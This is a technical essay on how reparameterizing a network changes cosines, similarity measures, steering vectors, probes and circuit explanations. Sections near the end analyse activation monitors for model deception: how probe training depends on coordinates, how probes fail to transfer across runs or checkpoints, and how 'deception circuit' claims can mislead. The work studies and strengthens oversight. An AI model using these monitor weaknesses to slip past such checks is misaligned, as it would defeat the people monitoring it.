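Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how similar two directions are. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), it is 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns v into (1, 10) and lowers the cosine to 0.10, though the next layer can undo the change exactly by dividing that coordinate by 10.

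Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus found this problem in recommender systems in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). The models they studied give each user and each item a vector and predict interest from the dot product. If every user's third coordinate doubles and every item's third coordinate halves, no prediction changes. When the training penalty depends only on the products, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. In a model with as many coordinates as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero.

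With a separate penalty on the user and item vectors, which works like weight decay, the vectors can change only by a rotation. Rotation doesn't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that these cosines aren't necessarily the ones that best capture similarity of meaning.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training with dot products and then measuring angles. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change the lengths. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, since a cosine already divides by the lengths. The reply is right for a large and varied set of items, but the proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, the items (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.28. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.5 and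 the second by 0.545 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.62.

The cosine similarity between a neural network's activations can change while its predicted labels stay the same. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and cancelled the matrix in the final layer. The predicted labels stayed the same on every test image, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.133 on average for handwritten digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10.

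Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found an overlap score of 0.72, which is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten with that score share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16% of each list was new, not the roughly 28% that Cain reports. With stronger stretching, where the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images got a different nearest neighbour. A pure rotation didn't change any image's nearest neighbour.

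### Where a network allows stretching

One objection is that Cain introduced the stretch artificially, while the rotations that a residual stream with RMSNorm allows preserve all angles. Whether this objection holds depends on where in the network someone reads the activations.

| Where the activations are read | What the weights can absorb | Cosines between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Rotations and one scale for the whole stream | survive |
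| Just after the RMSNorm gains | A separate scale for each coordinate | fail |
| Hidden neurons of a ReLU layer | Reordering and a separate positive scale for each neuron | fail |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a separate scale for each pair of entries | fail |
| Values inside a head, or queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix | fail |

RMSNorm cancels the single scale in the first row, so doubling everything that layers write to the stream leaves the output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the second row, multiplying a gain by 10 and dividing the weights that read that coordinate by 10 changes only the activations between the gain and those weights.

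So the objection holds for the residual stream, where most work on steering is done, but not inside attention heads. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys based on their cosine similarity. Two models that compute the same function can have different cosines between keys, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each and make them behave differently.

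A trained model has one particular set of weights, so one could argue that the angles in it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask researchers to show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing wider conclusions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give some evidence of such stability in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They report that networks trained from different random starts have similar directions of greatest variance, and therefore similar distances between examples. Training seems to determine some of the geometry that the architecture does not fix.

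### The causal inner product

If the ordinary dot product has no special status, we might get a better one from the model itself. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, try to do this at the output of a language model. There the model turns the text x into a vector λ(x), and each word y has its own vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to

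exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities alone. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it can't pick out one inner product as the right one. (An ordinary transformer can't absorb every such A, because of its final normalization, but it can absorb some that stretch.)

Park and colleagues therefore add a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. A word can change from English to French while staying male or female, so language and gender are separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't vary freely in both. A causal inner product is one that puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles. Their candidate is

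⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. It rests on the assumption that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with king at (0, 0), queen at (1, 0), roi at (1, 1) and reine at (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). These are the same two vectors whose cosine fell from 0.71 to 0.10 after the stretch. The inverse covariance matrix has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8), so the causal inner product of the two directions is 0. It is still 0 after the stretch, because the covariance changes along with the vectors.

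Multiplying a reader by the same matrix, the inverse covariance, gives a steering vector. Adding the gender direction (1, 0) itself to λ raises the score of queen relative to king by 1, but it also raises roi relative to king by 1, so it shifts the model's output toward French as well. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance gives (4, −4). Adding a quarter of that, (1, −1), raises queen relative to king by 1 and leaves the score of roi relative to king unchanged.

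This choice is principled but not unique. For a model of width d, putting separable concepts at right angles leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model they tested, d is 4,096.

Right angles are also weak evidence in a space that large, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the reported orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Yao and colleagues relay the argument that high dimension can produce near-orthogonality, and so can multiplying by an inverse covariance, which amounts to whitening. A useful control would be to measure the angles between pairs of concepts that are not separable, such as English-to-French and English-to-Russian.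 If those pairs are just as close to right angles, the angles are weak evidence about meaning.

In later work, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues argue that the natural geometry at this point is information geometry, which measures a step by how much it changes the predicted probabilities. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ changes no probability, so it doesn't change the length of a step. They use this geometry to steer with linear probes, and prove that their method changes other concepts as little as possible for a given change to the target concept.

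### Comparing two networks

Two networks can have different numbers of neurons and unrelated coordinates, so comparing their activations entry by entry does not work. The standard measures instead compare how the networks respond to the same examples.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's activations and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change the result. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average activations, computes the dot product between every two examples within each network, and measures how well the two tables of dot products agree. Rotations and uniform scaling don't change its result, but other invertible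 linear maps can.

In the table, a, b and c are uncorrelated signals that vary equally across the examples.

| First network | Second network | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | (a, 10b) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (10a, b) | (10a, c) | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

The networks in the top row contain exactly the same information at different scales. Those in the bottom row share only one of their two signals, but their CKA is almost 1 because the shared signal has a hundred times the variance of the others. If b were a faint sign that a model is deceiving its user, its absence from the second network would barely lower the CKA.

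Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure shouldn't ignore all invertible linear maps, as CCA does. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such a map can generally turn any network's activations on those examples into any other's, so the measure can't distinguish the networks. They also tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the corresponding layer of another had the highest similarity. This was true 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time with CCA and its variants.

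That is strong evidence for CKA in those networks, but it doesn't fully carry over to transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best. CKA's usual estimator can also give inflated scores on small samples, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. I would use CKA to test whether two networks arrange examples in a similar way, and CCA, with many more examples than neurons, to test whether they contain the same linearly readable information.

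### Whether separate runs share a representation

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues point out that whether this is true depends on which differences between representations count. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible linear map takes one to the other, convergence can be nearly trivial on a small sample. Models of different widths will almost never converge if all distances have to match. The usual tests fall between these two standards and ignore roughly the same differences as CKA.

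How similar separately trained copies of one architecture are also depends on which changes of parameterization are allowed. If only reordering the neurons is allowed, the copies are not very similar. Brown and colleagues found that, except in the narrowest networks, the best-matched neurons of two trained networks correlated less than those of two random, untrained networks.

Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and positive scaling of units at the join. At most layers, accuracy dropped by less than about 10 percentage points. An unrestricted linear map at the join preserved more accuracy.

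*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports that the residual streams of nine runs of Pythia-70M differ mainly by a rotation. The rotations look random. On one measure of distance from no rotation, they averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about 32.00. We should expect this if nothing in training favours particular directions.

The evidence that a rotation is enough to align two runs is less complete. A rotation let a dictionary from one run reconstruct most of the variance in another, but individual features agreed much less well. Across layers, the average correlation between a feature's strength in the two runs on the same text rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after. Variance, like CKA, mostly reflects the largest components, so the runs seem to share a coarse arrangement up to rotation, while their finer details may differ by more than a rotation.

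### Refusal and truthfulness directions

In the best-known safety result about a direction, Arditi and colleagues (2024) report that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. They found the direction by difference in means. Adding it to the activations made models refuse, and removing the activations' component along it stopped them from refusing. Yao and colleagues observe that the vector's length matters for adding but not for removing, so the two experiments support somewhat different claims.

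Removing a component also requires a metric. With activations (1, 0) and a refusal direction (1, 1), removal leaves (0.5, −0.5). If we first multiply the second coordinate by 10, remove the component in the new coordinates and convert back, we get (0.99, −0.01). The intervention removes almost nothing, although the direction was converted correctly. In the residual stream, where Arditi and colleagues worked, the architecture's symmetries are rotations and uniform scaling, and removal gives the same result after either one once we convert back.

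Steering strength doesn't survive uniform scaling. If someone doubles everything written to the residual stream, a steering vector of length 5 has half its former effect. Published methods also set the length differently. Yao and colleagues report that Contrastive Activation Addition equalizes vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, even though activations grow from layer to layer, and that Activation Addition uses the raw difference in activations. A coefficient of 2 therefore means different things in the two methods.

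To steer models towards truthful answers, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied a direction of length 1 by the standard deviation of the activations along it. If the activations double, so does the step added to them, which accounts for uniform scaling. But they steered inside attention heads, where the weights can compensate for any invertible linear change of coordinates, so whether a probe's weights are a sensible direction to add still depends on the coordinates.

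The claim that refusal uses a single direction survives any invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a map turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so it cannot make one direction into two. Experiments can still prove the claim wrong, and Wollschläger and colleagues have since described cones of directions that affect refusal.

The claim "refusal and harmfulness are nearly orthogonal" is more fragile. It depends on the metric, and although cosines do survive in the residual stream, we would expect random directions there to be nearly orthogonal too. A better test is to add the refusal vector and measure how much a harmfulness probe's score changes. This change is the same under every invertible linear map if the vector and the probe are both converted properly, and it is closer to what people usually want to know.

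### Monitors that read activations

An activation monitor runs a probe on a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. If we apply an invertible linear map to the activations and convert the probe to match, every score and every error stays the same, so the claim "this information is linearly readable" survives the change.

The probe that training finds can depend on the choice of coordinates. Most training recipes penalize large weights, and Yao and colleagues note that a change of coordinates leaves this penalty unchanged only if it is a rotation. Suppose that in all the training examples the activations are (1, 1) when the model is deceptive and (−1, −1) when it is honest. With a very small penalty, training finds the probe (0.5, 0.5), which relies on both coordinates equally. If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten, training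 finds (0.0099, 0.099), which relies almost entirely on the second.

Both probes classify the training data perfectly. On a new input with original activations (1, −1), the first gives 0 and the second gives −0.98, which classifies the input as honest with high confidence. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training would fix this case, but the result would then depend on rotations. Whitening makes the result independent of every invertible linear map, but it amplifies directions that contain mostly noise.

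A monitor's probe must also be updated when the model changes. Converting a probe is easy after a known rotation, but after a new training run the old probe is essentially a random direction. In a stream of width 512, its cosine with the right direction would typically be around 0.04. Continuing the same run can also make old directions unusable. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run at one layer. A dictionary moved between them did worse than guessing the average activation. After a fitted rotation it recovered 73% of the variance, compared with 91% on the checkpoint where it was trained. Fine-tuning may change the directions less. The paper cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on base models worked on chat models with only light retraining.

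An unconverted steering vector can disturb the model it is moved to. In the same experiments, three vectors from one Pythia run changed the predictions of other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own model. The paper calls this "inverted" transfer, but it measures the change with KL divergence, which has no sign and so can't show that the effect was reversed.

Fitting a rotation between two models takes one batch of ordinary text and no labels, so it is an easy way to transfer a monitor to a new model. But ordinary text mostly determines how the largest components rotate, and the fit may be inaccurate for a sign of deception, which may be small and rare. The transferred monitor still needs testing on labelled examples of deception from the new model.

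## Circuits and algorithms: how much freedom an explanation can bear

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but many researchers also want to know how the model uses it. They describe an algorithm, or series of steps from input to output, and the circuit that carries it out. For example, they might claim that four particular attention heads find the repeated name and copy the other one. Less of such an explanation survives as we allow more ways of rewriting the network.

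### Attention heads as products

The symmetries of attention can mix the entries of a head's value vector, so the claim that the fifth entry stores a name doesn't survive them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies two products that these symmetries leave unchanged. W_QᵀW_K determines how strongly one token attends to another, and W_O W_V determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. With rotary position embeddings, there is one query-key product for each distance between tokens.

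Rotating the residual stream still changes these products. If we ignore normalization, we can remove this dependence too by multiplying W_O W_V by the embedding matrix on one side and by the matrix that produces next-word scores on the other. The result is a table of how much attending to each word raises the score of each possible next word. "This head copies the word it attends to" is a claim about the diagonal of that table, so it survives the rotation.

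The products have more entries than their factors. For a head of width 64 in a model of width 768, W_O W_V has 589,824 entries, while W_O and W_V together have 98,304. François and Ravera propose training attention in terms of such invariant products, but they report no benchmarks.

Even the division of work between heads can be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on all the data, an engineer can move part of one head's output to the other. Only the sum of their value-output products matters on that data. So "head 3 copies names and head 7 does nothing" and "each head does half the copying" can describe the same behaviour.

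### Attributing an output to its inputs

Attribution methods divide an output among the inputs that produced it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require them to have implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Their example uses two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

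g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

These two networks give the same output on every input, although reordering and rescaling neurons can't turn one into the other. Both output 1 at (3, 1). The table compares two methods of explaining this output relative to a baseline input of (0, 0).

| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
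| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in each input. Here the gradient is zero for the first half of the line and (1, −1) for the second. A gradient depends only on the function, so the method is implementation invariant. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back layer by layer, so its result depends on where the network subtracts the 1.

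Implementation invariance is a good property for a claim about which inputs matter. But a method with this property can't distinguish f from g when the two networks compute the same function, and the purpose of describing an algorithm is often to distinguish them. Claims about algorithms have to be about a network's internals, so they can be expected to survive only a narrower class of changes than all those that preserve the function.

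### Allowing any smooth change of coordinates

Suppose each layer computes x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i), and we describe each hidden state x_i with new coordinates g_i(x_i), where g_i is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The layer then becomes g_{i+1}∘f_i∘g_i⁻¹, and the network as a whole computes the same function. Such a change of coordinates can bend the activation space as well as rotate or stretch it.

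Near a given point, the layer's Jacobian J (the matrix of its first derivatives) describes how the layer responds to small changes. The new coordinates turn J into BJA⁻¹, where A and B can be any invertible matrices. If J has rank r, some choice of A and B turns it into a matrix with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rank is therefore the only local property of a single layer that survives. It does carry some information, since a layer of width 512 that first compresses its input to 20 numbers has a Jacobian of rank at most 20 in all coordinates.

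Several layers in a row have slightly more structure, because the coordinates of one layer's output are also those of the next layer's input. Suppose the first layer keeps only the first coordinate. If the second layer also keeps only the first, that coordinate passes through both layers, but if it keeps only the second, nothing does. Each layer has rank 1 in both cases, but their product has rank 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. So the ranks of products of consecutive Jacobians also survive.

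A smooth invertible change of coordinates over the whole space also preserves topology. For example, it cannot turn the circle where x² + y² − 1 is zero into the line where x is zero.

This restriction is hard to detect from examples. *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (2025) studies functions built from an invertible network, a matrix and the inverse of another invertible network. Such a function can't send exactly three points to zero, because a matrix sends either one point or infinitely many to zero. Yet functions of this form can fit any finite dataset as closely as one likes, since the extra zeros can lie where there is no data.

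With this much freedom, neither sparsity nor the location of a computation is evidence about a network. Suppose a network has three invertible layers. If we describe each hidden state by the input that produced it, the first two layers copy their input and the third computes the whole function. If we describe each hidden state by the output it will lead to, the first layer computes the whole function and the other two copy. A layer that copies is about as sparse as a layer can be, but here that sparsity comes from our choice of coordinates.

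An explanation therefore needs some reason to prefer certain coordinates. There are several candidates:

- **The data.** Text comes as separate tokens and images as pixels with neighbours. A fully connected first layer can scramble this structure, but a convolution can't mix distant parts of an image, and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. The drawback is that we may be importing our own knowledge of the data instead of finding what the network learned.
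- **The initialization.** We could reject coordinates that change a lot when the weights change slightly and the behaviour stays the same. "Slightly" requires a distance between weight settings, and the spread of the initial weights provides a scale for it.
- **The training process.** Adam singles out axes, as the outliers in the residual stream show. But the optimizer's coordinates can also change, so a thorough analysis would have to treat the whole of training in this way and not just the final network.
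- **The architecture.** We could allow only changes that leave a network of the same kind. For most ReLU networks, that means reordering and rescaling neurons.

The architecture seems the best starting point, because it rules out changes that move computation into the coordinate map. But trained networks may lie near the exceptional settings where further changes are possible. And although ReLU gives us a reason to prefer the neuron axes over other linear coordinates, it doesn't single out one coordinate system once we allow curved ones.

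### Testing an algorithm by intervention

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a network follows a given algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require that

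τ(Run(network under intervention i)) = Run(algorithm under intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i in a stated set.

In a simplified version of their example, a network takes four bits and computes whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero exactly when the first pair is equal. We can therefore match these neurons to the algorithm's variable "first pair equal". On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), only the first pair is equal, so the answer is no. We then replace the two activations with their values from a run on (1, 0, 1, 0). In the algorithm, the matching change makes the variable false, so both pairs count as unequal and the answer becomes yes. If the network's answer also becomes yes, the network passes this test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's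 answer matches the algorithm's.

An algorithm's variables may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map φ, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, applies φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an invertible translation carries an abstraction over to a reparameterized model. If the activations h become Rh, the alignment map φ becomes φR⁻¹. But the method must allow the new map, and usually it allows only rotations and reflections. Suppose the activations are (a, b) and the algorithm's variable is a. If an engineer changes the activations to (a + b, b) and compensates in the next layer, no rotation makes it possible to swap a without changing b, so a network that passed the test before can now fail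 it.

Limits on the size of a map cause a similar problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that make no vector longer. If an engineer divides the activations by 100 and compensates later in the network, a map must be 100 times as large to return the same values as before, and may then exceed the limit.

### Any algorithm can match

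Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if φ can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
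3. For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer would lead to that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The match holds for all swaps whose inserted values come from runs on other inputs, including runs that themselves contain swaps.

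In the proof, the map φ in effect carries out the algorithm. This is possible because the activations are different for every input and therefore identify it. φ can compute the algorithm's variable for that input and write the result into one coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep the rest of the information. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can output activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

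Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights satisfy the second condition with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail, since some language models may be unable to produce certain outputs. They also describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting, so the theorem doesn't establish that anyone could learn the map from data.

Their experiments suggest that learning such a map is often possible. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an invertible neural network as the map. Accuracy on the swaps was perfect even for models with random weights, which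 can't do the task. The trained 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every checkpoint. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

A second experiment is more worrying, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. They trained small networks to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)". The same function can be written as "B and (A or C)", which requires different intermediate results. They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm. At its second layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 0.75. With nonlinear maps the difference almost disappeared, which removed most of the evidence about which algorithm the network used. The pattern was the same when they trained a network to store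 the intermediate results of the second algorithm, with the wrong algorithm scoring about 0.65 under linear maps.

One algorithm for comparing vectors was hard to match. It copies the first vector and does everything else at the end, and it scored around 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but not 1.28 million, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that it was too small.

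### Limits on the map

One response is to require that the map generalize. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This strongly supports testing on new kinds of input, though the evidence comes from one task. Requiring generalization also doesn't solve the problem of the two logical algorithms, where the maps did generalize to new examples.

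Geiger and colleagues connect the issue to an older debate in philosophy. If we allow any mapping from physical states to computational states, almost any physical system implements almost any computation, so philosophers have long looked for stricter rules. Geiger and colleagues argue that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. On this view, an explanation has to help us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't tried.

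Another response is to limit the map's complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network hasn't learned. They tried control tasks, plots of accuracy against complexity, and description length, but never agreed on one rule. Sutter and colleagues find the results for linear maps intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify preferring those maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

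Linear maps are still a reasonable choice for transformers, because each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix. A later layer can pick out a linear feature directly, but it can make little use of a feature that takes a ten-layer network to decode. This argument depends on the architecture, so an explanation that relies on it survives linear changes of parameterization but not nonlinear ones.

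### The interaction basis

Instead of limiting the map, Bushnaq and colleagues construct coordinates that come out the same whichever linear coordinates they start from. Their interaction basis takes three steps:

1. Rotate and stretch the activations until they are uncorrelated and vary equally over the data. Drop any direction in which they don't vary.
2. Compute M, the average of JᵀJ over the data, where J is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to these new activations. M measures how strongly the output responds to each direction.
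3. Use the eigenvectors of M as axes. Drop those with eigenvalue zero and rescale the rest.

If we replace the activations h with Rh, where R is invertible, the first step removes all of R's effect except a possible rotation. M and its eigenvectors rotate in the same way, so the final features can change only in sign, unless two eigenvalues are equal.

For example, let a and b be uncorrelated signals with variance 1, and suppose the activations are (a, 10b) and the output is a + b. The first step gives (a, b). The output responds equally to both, so only the direction of their sum has a non-zero eigenvalue, and the method keeps a single feature proportional to a + b. Starting from activations (a, b) gives the same feature. In the original coordinates, principal component analysis would put b first, because b accounts for 99% of the variance.

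In a follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a version that measures effects on the next layer instead of the final output. They compared it with principal components in several networks and used integrated gradients to measure interactions between features.

Five small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 113. Across their middle layers, the new basis had 3 features that seemed irrelevant to later computation, compared with about 14 for principal components. It needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five models, and across the feedforward layer in only three. Its features were not consistently easier to interpret.

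It did better in small CIFAR-10 classifiers, where it isolated a single direction that separates animals from vehicles. In one classifier, setting that feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gain supports the animal-vehicle interpretation, though some improvement is expected because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

In GPT-2 small, the first four features tracked a token's position in the text, and the others the researchers examined were not particularly interpretable. They could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis while raising the loss by no more than 0.1. They conclude that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models, and they found features from sparse autoencoders easier to understand. An invariant description can therefore be just as hard to read as one that depends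 on the coordinates. The basis also can't have more features than the layer has dimensions, so it would miss structure if the model represents more features than that.

### Splitting up the weights

Some newer methods decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) writes the full list of weights as a sum of components. Each component should be simple, and only a few should be necessary on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads the activations along v and writes its result along u. A small learned function estimates which pieces matter on each input, and training penalizes changes in the output caused by removing random amounts of the other pieces.

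This form suits the symmetries well. A function-preserving change that turns a matrix W into MWR⁻¹ turns each piece uvᵀ into (Mu)(R⁻ᵀv)ᵀ. So u transforms like a steering vector and v like a probe, and removing a piece has the same effect on the output as before. The training objectives are less robust. For example, the 2025 methods measure weight errors with Euclidean distance, which changes under stretching, although this doesn't matter if the pieces add up exactly to W.

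The weights alone do not determine the pieces. A 2 × 2 identity matrix can be split into pieces along (1, 0) and (0, 1), or into pieces along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one piece per input and the second needs two. The preference for few active pieces therefore selects the first split, but different data could select the second. Both papers rely mainly on small networks with known mechanisms, so they are better evidence that the approach can recover a mechanism than that it will do so in a large language model.

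### Claims about a deception circuit

Suppose a developer reports that a model has a deception circuit of 12 attention heads and 200 neurons. To judge the claim, we need to know which changes of coordinates it should survive, which maps the researchers allowed between activations and labels, and which inputs they tested. We also need to know how they intervened on the circuit, because common interventions differ in how much they depend on the coordinates. The table shows whether each intervention, when applied to a layer's entire activation vector, has the same effect after a change of coordinates.

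| Replace the activations with | Invertible linear maps | Linear maps plus a shift | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | survives | fails | fails |
| Their average over the data | survives | survives | fails |
| Their values from another run | survives | survives | survives |

Shifting a layer's activations can preserve the network's function because the next layer's biases can cancel the shift. But the shift moves the origin, so setting the activations to zero is no longer the same intervention. Replacing only part of a layer also requires choosing what to hold fixed, as does removing a refusal direction.

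Now suppose the developer finds that replacing the circuit's activations with those from an honest run cuts the share of false answers from 60% to 10% on new topics. This result is about outputs, so it holds in any coordinates as long as the intervention is converted too. Calling this a "deception" circuit goes beyond that result, because a circuit for role-play or for agreeing with the user could produce the same drop. Telling these explanations apart requires further tests in which they predict different outputs.

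An intervention can also produce the behaviour itself, as the maps for random Pythia models did. If the developer used a learned map, the same procedure should fail both on a model with random weights and when used to test a deliberately wrong algorithm. Using a simple map makes a positive finding more convincing but a negative one weaker. If researchers search only for linear features and find no deception circuit, the model could still encode deception nonlinearly.
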